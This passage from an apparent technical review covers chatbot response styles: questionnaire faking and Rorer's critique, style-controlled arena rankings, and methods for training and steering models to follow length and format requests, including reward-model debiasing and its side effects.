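The pairs recovered the assigned personalities less well, though most correlations with the true profiles stayed at 0.50 or above. This may be partly because they gave 30 answers instead of 60. Fewer answers also make the scores noisier, which could lower the measured effect of faking, because the formula divides by the spread of the changes. Noise is unlikely to explain the drop from 45 significant shifts to 4, but a comparison with equal numbers of answers would show how much it contributes.

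The models had been told to make a good impression, so their shifts on the rating scale were a form of compliance. The experiment shows that matched pairs resist deliberate faking, but it doesn't show how much models skew their answers favorably without being told to. The paired design is useful for studying style requests because the same model plays the same person on the same items and only the instruction changes. A tester could use the same effect size to compare replies to "be brief" and "be thorough". Forced choice has no obvious equivalent for style requests, because a user who asks for prose needs a reply, not a comparison between two statements.

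### Rorer's charge that response styles are a myth

All these methods assume that there is a style to measure. The psychologist Leonard Rorer disputed this in *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965). According to *ACQUIESCENT RESPONSE TENDENCY* (2005), which defends balanced scales, critics such as Rorer relied mainly on the finding that different measures of acquiescence often hardly correlate. If someone agrees too much on one questionnaire but not on the next, the questionnaire explains the excess agreement better than a trait of the person does.

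Some of Rorer's opponents conceded that agreement bias had limits. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concluded that it was a major factor on scales of authoritarianism but not on the MMPI, a long personality inventory used in clinics. The authoritarianism scales had ambiguous items, all scored in one direction, and the bias appeared when respondents were uncertain. This fits the idea that acquiescence is a readiness to agree with items when people don't know how to answer them, which Messick (1966) traces to the early research in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*.

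Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas think that later evidence of stability over time may be enough to answer Rorer, but their review also includes evidence for his main point. In 2010, De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten compared counts from a survey's ordinary items with counts from unrelated items added to measure response style. The correlation between the two was moderate to strong for extreme style but low to very low for acquiescence, so Rorer's criticism still has some force for acquiescence.

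Plieninger simulated answers that contained extreme response style and acquiescence, then analysed them without accounting for the styles. In many situations the bias was small or negligible, but it grew as the styles became more strongly correlated with the trait being measured.

That correlation can make unrelated traits look more closely related. Suppose two uncorrelated traits each have a variance of 1, and a style with a variance of 0.1 adds to the scores on both. The scores correlate at 0.09 if the style is uncorrelated with the traits, and at 0.22 if it has a correlation of 0.3 with each.

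Data from real questionnaires partly support Plieninger's result. In *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, adding styles to a statistical model improved its fit, but people's trait estimates hardly changed when the researchers measured extreme style on a varied set of items. Extreme and midpoint style were mostly unrelated to personality, but acquiescence was strongly related to several traits, which is more dangerous. Response styles can also distort comparisons between groups. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite work by Moors in which a difference between men and women in passive leadership was spurious, because women used the ends of the scale more.

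The case for taking response styles seriously is stronger for chatbots' questionnaire answers than for people's, since Meyer and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the differences between models to bias. When a user requests a style, a habit that overrides the request is a problem whether or not it distorts any correlation, but Rorer's question about generality still applies. Before calling a chatbot "verbose" or "list-prone", a tester should check whether the chatbots that still use bullets in advice when asked not to also do so in letters and summaries. If they don't, a single score for the habit would be misleading, and testers should measure each kind of task separately.

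## Adjusting comparison scores for style

Like questionnaire scores, chatbot rankings mix quality with habit. In an *arena*, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better reply. Longer replies tend to win. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected blind votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained, and the longer reply won 72% of the decisive votes. A chatbot can therefore climb a ranking just by writing more, and several rankings now try to subtract the effect of length.

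### The regression

Arenas usually turn votes into scores with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models, in which the difference between two scores gives the log-odds of a win. The adjusted version adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in style, such as reply length or number of bullets, changes the log-odds of winning a vote. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, which is a log-odds of 0.405, and A's longer replies account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of A's lead came from length.

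The 0.30 comes from comparing battles. If A's win rate against B is higher when A's reply is much longer and lower when the two replies are about equal in length, the regression attributes the difference in win rate to length.

Survey researchers do something similar with an index of response style, such as a count of extreme answers. Costa and Hauck explain that a regression can include the index as a control variable, so that the analysis compares people as if they used the scale alike. The index comes from unrelated survey items, which keeps the opinion under study out of it. An arena, however, measures style on the same replies that people are judging, so if a better answer needs more words, some of its quality ends up in γ. The arena can't copy the survey design by giving each chatbot one fixed style value, because that value would coincide with the chatbot's identity, and the regression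 couldn't separate their effects on the votes.

### AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Two projects established the practice in 2024. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a chatbot and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions and a judge model picks the better replies. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this model to the judge's choices:

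log-odds of a win = quality difference + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction difficulty

The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once a reply is much longer than the baseline's. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both replies were the same length.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its ordinary replies was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the adjustment, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose replies were longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

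The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena didn't yet adjust for length itself, so this suggests that the judge model had favoured long replies more than people did. It doesn't show that people's own preference for long replies was harmless.

Chatbot Arena introduced its own adjustment that August. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the arena, describes a regression with four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as

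(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

which makes a difference of 20 tokens large between replies of 20 and 40 tokens and tiny between replies of 500 and 520. LMSYS then standardised these differences. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for the other features were between 0.019 and 0.031, but the one for lists rose to 0.111 when the regression left out length, because long replies tend to contain more lists.

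The choice of features affected the ranking:

| Chatbot | Rank with no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

### Style control in 2026

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. According to Huang and colleagues, its leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but it publishes only one version of its code, image and video rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

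Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search ranking went back to showing scores not adjusted for style by default, because style affected votes differently in search. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for some of its battles. One corrects for a preference for the reply on the left, and the other for the advantage a chatbot has when a chatbot from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

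Other rankings have adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control among its methods, and Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, applies it by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded how Compar:IA's ranking changed on 27 July 2026 when they switched the control on:

| Chatbot | Rank without control | Rank with control |
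| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The first two changes look like corrections to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better chatbot. But the control also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro down twelve places and left it below Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though 3.1 Pro scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

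Zilinskas and colleagues tested this more broadly in a separate analysis of about 127,000 French-language votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the seven capability benchmarks they could use. None of the differences was statistically clear, so the data don't show that either ranking is better. Chatbots that formatted more had higher raw scores (a correlation of 0.60), which could mean that formatting wins votes or that better chatbots format more. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running experiments that vary the formatting of otherwise identical replies.

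Their data also show why the regression needs a term for each chatbot's identity. When the regression omitted those terms, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29% higher odds of winning, compared with only 11% when it included them. Much of the apparent effect of bold text came from differences between chatbots that use a lot of it and chatbots that don't.

A coefficient from one arena also doesn't necessarily apply to another. Huang and colleagues estimated 0.29 for list items in their first round of voting, about nine times LMSYS's figure for lists. Their coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in that round to 0.39 in the next, though with wide margins of error.

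### When the user asked for a short reply

All these adjustments treat length as separate from quality, which is reasonable when the user hasn't mentioned length. But when a user asks for under 100 words, length is part of the reply's quality, and adjusting for it can remove evidence that a trained style overrode the request.

Suppose chatbots A and B give equally good advice, and every prompt asks for under 100 words. A always complies, while B writes 400 words half the time. Raters split evenly when both comply and prefer A 80% of the time when B runs over, so A wins 65% of all comparisons. Because the two tie when their replies are equally long, the regression attributes A's lead to length and adjusts its win rate to 50%. B therefore gets the same adjusted score as A, despite ignoring the word limit in half of its replies.

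AlpacaEval's method could produce this result because it fits a separate φ for each chatbot. Arena fits one coefficient for all chatbots, and if most prompts don't mention length, that coefficient will reflect voters' general taste for long replies. The adjusted score is then poor evidence of whether a chatbot did what the user asked. If a user asks for a detailed report and gets three sentences, the adjustment raises the chatbot's score to make up for the short reply, which hides part of the override. If the user asks for three sentences and gets a report, the adjustment lowers the score to offset an advantage the long reply didn't have.

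Dubois and colleagues called a score "gameable" if an instruction to be concise or detailed changed the score a lot. This makes sense if a developer adds the instruction to get a better score. But if the instruction comes from a user, a good score should depend on whether the chatbot followed it.

### Entering the deviation from the request

The fix is to replace raw length in the regression with each reply's deviation from the request. For a target of 100 words, the deviation could be the absolute value of log(length/100). For a limit of 100 words, replies over the limit would use the same formula and all others would get zero. For a request for prose, the deviation could be 1 if the reply contains bullets and 0 otherwise. The coefficient then measures how many votes a chatbot loses by missing the request.

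This helps only if the tester keeps that loss in the score or reports it separately. Subtracting the loss, as style control subtracts the effect of length, would hide the override again.

Raters may also like long replies even when the prompt asked for short ones. Balanced requests can separate this taste from the value of compliance. Suppose raters compare two replies with the same content, one of 100 words and one of 400:

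| Request | Short reply wins | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 60% | 0.41 |
| 400 words | 20% | −1.39 |

As with pull and responsiveness, half the sum of the log-odds gives the effect of taste, −0.49, and half the difference gives the effect of compliance, 0.90. A tester who wants the ranking to reward compliance would remove only the effect of taste. The short reply's win rate after a request for 100 words would then be 71%, compared with 60% before any adjustment and 50% if the tester removed both effects.

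Adding a term for what the user asked for is a proposal, and neither the AlpacaEval formula nor the LMSYS formula has one. Someone would have to extract the requested value from each prompt, which is easy for "under 100 words" and hard for "keep it short". Testers who write their own prompts avoid this difficulty.

A score can also measure compliance directly, without votes, but the result depends on how it counts failures. Arena's ranking of AI agents includes a steerability score that originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and getting things right the first time earned nothing. Since September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. It applies to agents' work in general rather than to style specifically.

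### When scores feed back into training

Adjusting a ranking for style changes the chatbots' scores without changing how they respond. For example, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first based on the same replies.

Scores can affect a model's behaviour if developers train on them or on the votes behind them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers, which gives them a way to do this. Developers who train a reward model on such votes can correct for the reward model's preference for length.

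In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues gave each of ten AI agents the votes on the chatbot it had trained and three more days to improve it. The description of the data didn't mention that long replies tended to win. Five of the ten chatbots then wrote longer replies. The median reply from the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-adjusted score rose from 207 points below a reference chatbot to 35 below. A gain that large after adjusting for length suggests many of its original replies were too short to be useful. The median reply from the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and the chatbot stayed level with the reference. The two rounds used different questions and the agents could also use other data, so the votes may not explain all of these changes.

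Training a chatbot to maximise length-adjusted scores could teach it to give uselessly short replies to difficult questions. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the replies being short. A penalty on large length coefficients lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

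## Training and steering models to follow style requests

A developer who wants to change a chatbot's replies, and not just its score, can aim to make a style less common for all users or to make the chatbot drop it when a user asks. OpenAI sought the first when it removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and the second when it changed how ChatGPT handles em dashes in November 2025.

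These are easy to confuse, because both improve compliance with requests for less. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 words by default, and a quarter of the gap remains after any request for a length:

| | No request | Asked for 100 words | Asked for 700 words | Responsiveness (ideal 300) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 400 | 175 | 625 | 225 |
| Default lowered | 200 | 125 | 575 | 225 |
| Default made to yield | 400 | 115 | 685 | 285 |

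Lowering the default to 200 words shortens replies without changing responsiveness. The reply to a 100-word request drops from 175 words to 125, which is closer to the requested length, but the reply to a 700-word request gets shorter too. The chatbot follows requests better only in the last row.

### Prompts and stored preferences

The easiest remedy is a better request, and naming the exact feature helps. Freeburg's ban on Markdown, for example, left most of GPT-4.1's em dashes in place. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists instructions that tended not to keep GPT-5's replies short, including limits in characters or sentences, minimum word counts, and generous maximums such as 200 words. A 190-word reply satisfies a 200-word maximum, so a user who wants 60 words should ask for that length.

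*Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model count words as it drafts and then tidy the text in a separate step. The paper reports that this produces more accurate lengths than a plain request. The method mainly addresses miscounting, so it might help a model that aims for 100 words and writes 130, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce bullet points.

Repeating the request can also help, though it did almost nothing for Llama 3.3 70B in Kruthof's tests.

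Custom instructions set a personal default, and verbosity settings, such as the low, medium and high levels that OpenAI introduced for developers with GPT-5, set a default length. Someone who has stored "be brief" may still sometimes want a detailed explanation, and under OpenAI's Model Spec the later instruction should take precedence. A tester should therefore check both that the stored preference takes effect and that a later request for the opposite overrides it.

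Developers can also write such preferences into a *system prompt*, an instruction that applies to every conversation. Anthropic used Claude 3's system prompt to request concise replies to very simple questions and thorough replies to complex ones. When Yuan and colleagues mentioned this prompt in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), they knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

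### Editing a direction inside the model

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some styles seem to correspond to directions in that space.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, found such directions by running 10,000 harmless instructions through a model twice, once without any instruction about style and once with a system prompt such as "Always answer in 50 words or fewer." At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two runs' activations at the last token and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one candidate direction per layer, and they had GPT-4 pick the one that worked best.

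They then edited the model's weights. If W is a matrix through which a layer writes its updates and r is the chosen direction, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

The term r rᵀW is the part of the layer's output that points along r. The edit multiplies this part by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged, so when α is 1.2 the part becomes 2.2 times as large. Changing the plus to a minus weakens the style, and setting α to 1 then removes that part completely. Because the edit only multiplies, it can't create something the layers don't already produce. This is consistent with one of the failures Xu and Sheng report, in which the method could make a model poetic but couldn't produce a convincing botanist specialising in subtropical orchids.

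They compared the edit with a system prompt and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B over eight styles, including concise, verbose and poetic, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Quality (1 to 10) | Replies in the requested style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
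| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit followed by DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

In these averages, the system prompt scores slightly higher than the edit on adherence and clearly higher on quality, although Xu and Sheng write that the edit achieves substantially higher adherence than system prompts. The edit did better with mixed styles. An edit for a pessimistic and poetic style succeeded in 95% of replies, while a system prompt for a mixed style succeeded in 75%.

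The evidence for editing the model comes mostly from long conversations. Xu and Sheng gave the model a context window of 8,192 tokens and ran conversations of up to 40 turns, which mixed small talk with questions that needed long answers. When the window was full, the oldest text dropped out. With a system prompt at the start, the replies kept the style until about turn 36, when the prompt dropped out and adherence immediately fell to zero. Repeating the prompt at every turn preserved the style but took up 40% of the window, which was full by turn 23. The edited model kept the style in over 98% of replies and needed no space for instructions.

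A product that drops old messages but always keeps the system prompt would avoid the failure at turn 36 without any editing. The prompt worked well until it disappeared, so this test doesn't reproduce the gradual fading that Reani and colleagues found. The sudden collapse is still interesting because the window must have contained many earlier replies in the requested style, yet they didn't sustain it.

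An edit gives the model a new default style, which may be no easier for users to override than the old one. Everyone who uses a copy edited to be concise gets concise replies, and Xu and Sheng don't report whether that copy would write a long reply if asked. A developer could keep several edited copies and switch between them, but would then need another system to interpret each request.

### Correcting the reward model

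Since some defaults come from reward models, a developer can also correct a reward model's scores before they shape a chatbot. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, do this without retraining the reward model. They used 500 examples to find the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the question. When the reward model scores a new reply, they fix those neurons at their median values, so that these features have less influence on which reply scores higher.

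In one example, a long reply with bold text explains autumn leaves with an invented "autumn hormone", while a short, plain reply is correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the incorrect reply slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. With the neurons fixed, it scored the correct reply higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

The average effects were modest. Shinoda and colleagues used another reward model, GRM, to choose between replies, then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on those choices with DPO. They repeated this with the correction and with a simple penalty for each character of length. The table shows how Gemma's replies changed after training.

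| Scores used | Length | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | +16% | +11% | +19% | +43% |
| Neurons fixed | +14% | +1% | +17% | +36% |
| Length penalty | −10% | −2% | +57% | +23% |

The correction almost stopped the growth in paragraphs but had little effect on the other features. When FsfairX chose the replies, the correction had almost no effect on any feature. The length penalty had a much stronger effect, but it left replies shorter than before training and with more exclamation marks (0.66 per reply, up from 0.42).

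Penalties can also overcorrect. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested a form of DPO with a length penalty, which removed 77–89% of the length that ordinary DPO added. But the trained model then preferred the shorter of two replies, so the penalty had reversed the length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that such corrections lose accuracy because people want different lengths for different questions.

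Developers may want a model to give shorter responses by default. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics models with a penalty on length, adjusted during training to meet a token budget. The models' output became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy. It also shrank by 44% on tests of general knowledge and other languages, so the shorter default spread beyond mathematics.

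None of these corrections accounts for what the user asked for, and some could make compliance harder to reward. Zhao and colleagues, for example, retrain a reward model so that its scores correlate as little as possible with the scores their second network predicts from length. If that worked perfectly across all prompts, length would no longer help predict the score, and a developer who wanted to reward replies for staying under 100 words would need to add a separate signal.

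### The same question with different limits

Ordinary reward models may give little reward for compliance. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human preferences, then replaced each test prompt with an unrelated one or with the words "empty prompt". The models still preferred the same reply in at least 85% of cases. When two replies both answered the question but only one met a stated length limit, the models picked the right one about half the time, no better than chance. These models may therefore give almost no reward for meeting a length limit, less than the invented 0.05 for complying in the earlier example with lists. They were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

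In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed a remedy that adds length limits to the prompts in preference data. Suppose people preferred a 300-word reply to a 120-word one. The training data repeats this pair twice, once with a limit of 310 words and once with a limit of 200. Both replies meet the first limit, so the long one is still marked as better. Only the short one meets the second, so it is marked as better there. If people had preferred the short reply originally, it is marked as better under both limits. Yuan and colleagues made 5,954 such pairs from 3,200 ordinary ones and trained on both sets with DPO, so that training also covered prompts without a limit.

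They tested the result on about 800 prompts, setting each limit at the length of the shortest reply from three strong models. These are the results for Llama 2 70B:

| Training | Average words, limit not stated | Average words, limit stated | Over the limit, not stated | Over the limit, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 211 | 216 | 61% | 66% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 187 | 178 | 49% | 45% |
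| DPO with length limits | 220 | 151 | 66% | 7% |

The penalty lowered the default length, and replies broke the limit less often whether or not the prompt mentioned it. Training on limits left the default length about the same but got the model to depart from it when the prompt gave a limit. In Llama 3 8B, however, this training also cut the default from 188 words to 158.

All of the limits were maximums, and all used the same sentence, so the results don't show that the model would follow "at least 300 words" or "keep it under a page". The data also leaned towards brevity. By the rule that Yuan and colleagues describe, the shorter reply wins in 4,060 of the 5,954 new pairs, or 68%. (They give 1,083 as the number of pairs in which the limit reversed the winner, but their rule implies 1,894.)

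Cai and colleagues also added minimum lengths. When they trained reward models directly on such pairs, the models quickly learned to apply the limits but became worse at judging content. They therefore kept the reply fixed and varied the prompt. A reply should score lower if the prompt sets a limit the reply breaks than if it sets no limit, and higher if the prompt sets a limit the reply meets. Because the reply is the same on both sides of the comparison, the model can't succeed by favouring long or well-written replies.

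Training on both kinds of comparison raised accuracy in judging content, on pairs that controlled for length, from 54–61% to 70–73%. With only one kind, it stayed at 50–59%, and accuracy on length limits was 33–46%, worse than guessing. A reward model trained only on broken limits scored replies lower whenever the prompt contained a limit, even when the reply met it.

### Why balanced requests help in training

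This is the best evidence that training data needs balanced requests, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the share of a chatbot's replies that contain lists, and suppose each reply earns 1 point if it follows the request and 0 if it doesn't. If every request is for prose, the average reward is 1 − p, and a chatbot can earn full marks by never using lists. Training could then remove lists even for users who want them. If half the requests are for lists and half for prose, a chatbot that ignores the request earns

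½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of p. It can do better only by using lists more often after a request for lists than after a request for prose. Training on balanced requests therefore rewards responsiveness and gives no reward for changing the default alone. The developer still needs some prompts with no request, because otherwise nothing in the data controls what the default will be.

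### Rewards from automatic checks

When a program can check a request, training doesn't need pairs of replies. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used about 8,700 prompts with targets from 10 to 4,000 words and this reward:

reward = max(0, 1 − |length − target| / target)

If the target is 100 words, a 90-word reply gets a reward of 0.9, a 180-word reply gets 0.2 and anything over 200 words gets nothing. Because the targets vary widely, a model that always wrote replies of the same length would get little reward. For each prompt, the model writes four replies, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

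This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on LIFEBench, the test of requested lengths, from 44 to 67 for targets under 4,000 words. But its score on IFEval, the broader test of format requests, fell from 86 to 73. IFEval scores fell in three of the four models tested, so training on one kind of request can weaken compliance with others. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the right length did worse. It made the same model's average error on short targets about four times as large, perhaps because the training examples included no responses of the wrong length.

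*LARFT* adds a counting exercise to the reinforcement learning. The model has to state how many words its own reply contains, and a program supplies the right answer. With this exercise, Llama 3.1 8B reached 78 on LIFEBench and still scored 81 on IFEval. Counting practice without the length reward barely changed how well models met length targets, but it made later training with the reward more effective. This suggests that a model needs to practice both counting and using its count to control length.

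The same approach should work for bullets, emojis and dashes, which are easier to count than words. The 41 pairs of opposite requests from Balp-Straffon and colleagues already come with programs that could supply the rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues' suspicion about IFEval is a reason to leave some types of request out of training and test on those.

### Learning from complaints

Users often complain when a chatbot ignores a request, and their complaints can serve as training data. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects. Their method calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice, with and without the objection in the prompt:

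advantage = log(probability with the objection / probability without it)

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.6, and the user's objection lowers it to 0.03. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES" after such a request. If the user changes the subject instead of objecting, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

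Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from real conversations, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Scores on IFEval rose by a small amount, 0.2 to 1.3 points, but the data needed no new labels. Qwen3 8B still gained 0.6 points when trained on unfiltered conversations.

Training on a user's complaint can weaken a model's default style or teach the model to override that default when asked, depending on whether the original prompt included the request. "I said yes or no only" refers to a request the model had already received, so training on it should strengthen compliance. If a user who never mentioned length says "Too long", the model learns to write less even when nobody has asked it to, which could suit this user but not others.

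In a second experiment, the model adapted to one simulated user at a time. After 50 exchanges with a user who preferred concise, casual summaries, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3 4B's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste switched to detailed and professional after 250 exchanges, further training quickly reversed the model's earlier adaptation. Qwen3 8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real users might be harder to satisfy. The experiment also didn't test whether a model adapted to concise summaries would write a detailed one on request, without further training.

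Users can also make a model worse when it learns from them. Someone could object to every accurate warning until the model stopped giving them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish such a user from one with a fair complaint.

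## Checking whether a fix moved the problem elsewhere

A fix for one style can change others, and a tester who measured only the targeted style would miss those changes. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, training Gemma with a length penalty left its replies shorter but with 57% more exclamation marks, three times the increase from training without the penalty.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies failures in which a correction makes training rely less on one style, but training then relies more on another and the replies get no better. This can happen when a reward model overrates several styles that are correlated in the chatbot's replies.

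Penalizing long replies, for example, may also make a chatbot sound more certain. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds length, so the penalty discourages it. Reward models already tend to score hedged replies lower. *One Bias After Another* tested how often five reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one, and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with a hedge.

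Whether a reply agrees with the user is also linked to its length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. This may be because disagreement needs more explanation.

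### A length penalty and its side effects

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot from Meta, by reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the reply / 100)

They set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0, 4 or 8, and ran the training for 600 steps with four different random seeds at each strength. They then measured reply length on 50 new prompts and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. The model also stated the probability that each of its TriviaQA answers was right. The table gives averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

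| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per reply | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |

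The stronger penalty made replies 17% shorter than training without a penalty, but the model also gave about a quarter fewer right answers on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to accuracy too. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% of the time with the stronger one. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, so a tester who relied on that exam would have concluded that shortening the replies did no harm.

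Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty must be responsible for the change. It is less clear that the model substituted confidence for length. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 24 points with no penalty and 43 with the stronger one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and higher confidence for only 4, so the model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often and didn't lower its stated confidence to match.

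Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as substitution because the rise in confidence, though small, was statistically significant. They didn't directly test whether training had come to rely more on the reward model's bias toward confidence. The wide interval for TriviaQA, from 29% to 52%, also leaves the size of the loss uncertain. The experiment covers only one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

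The penalty had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it, despite the link between agreement and length. But this kind of penalty can affect styles other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who used the same form of penalty with other models and found excessively cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed examples but didn't compare the rate with that of an unpenalised model. Testers should measure several styles because they can't safely predict which one will change.

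### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies that people or other chatbots wrote. They look at whether its scores still rise with length and how often it scores the better reply higher. But training pushes a chatbot towards whatever high-scoring replies it can write, and the fixed set may contain few replies like those.

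Lamparth and colleagues prove that, because of this gap, a fixed test set can completely fail to show what a correction will do in training. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, each measured in standard deviations, and a correction removes length from the sum. On a fixed test set where the three are uncorrelated, the correction works perfectly. Its effect in training depends on how the three are correlated in the starting chatbot's own replies. Under the policy formula with β at 1, training raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the features in the reward, where a feature's correlation with itself is 1. If quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with confidence, training on the original score raises quality by 1.5, while training on the corrected score raises it by only 1.

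This table adapts their proof to a chatbot whose confident replies are, if anything, shorter. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated throughout. The last four columns compare training on the corrected score with training on the original.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Length | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
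| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

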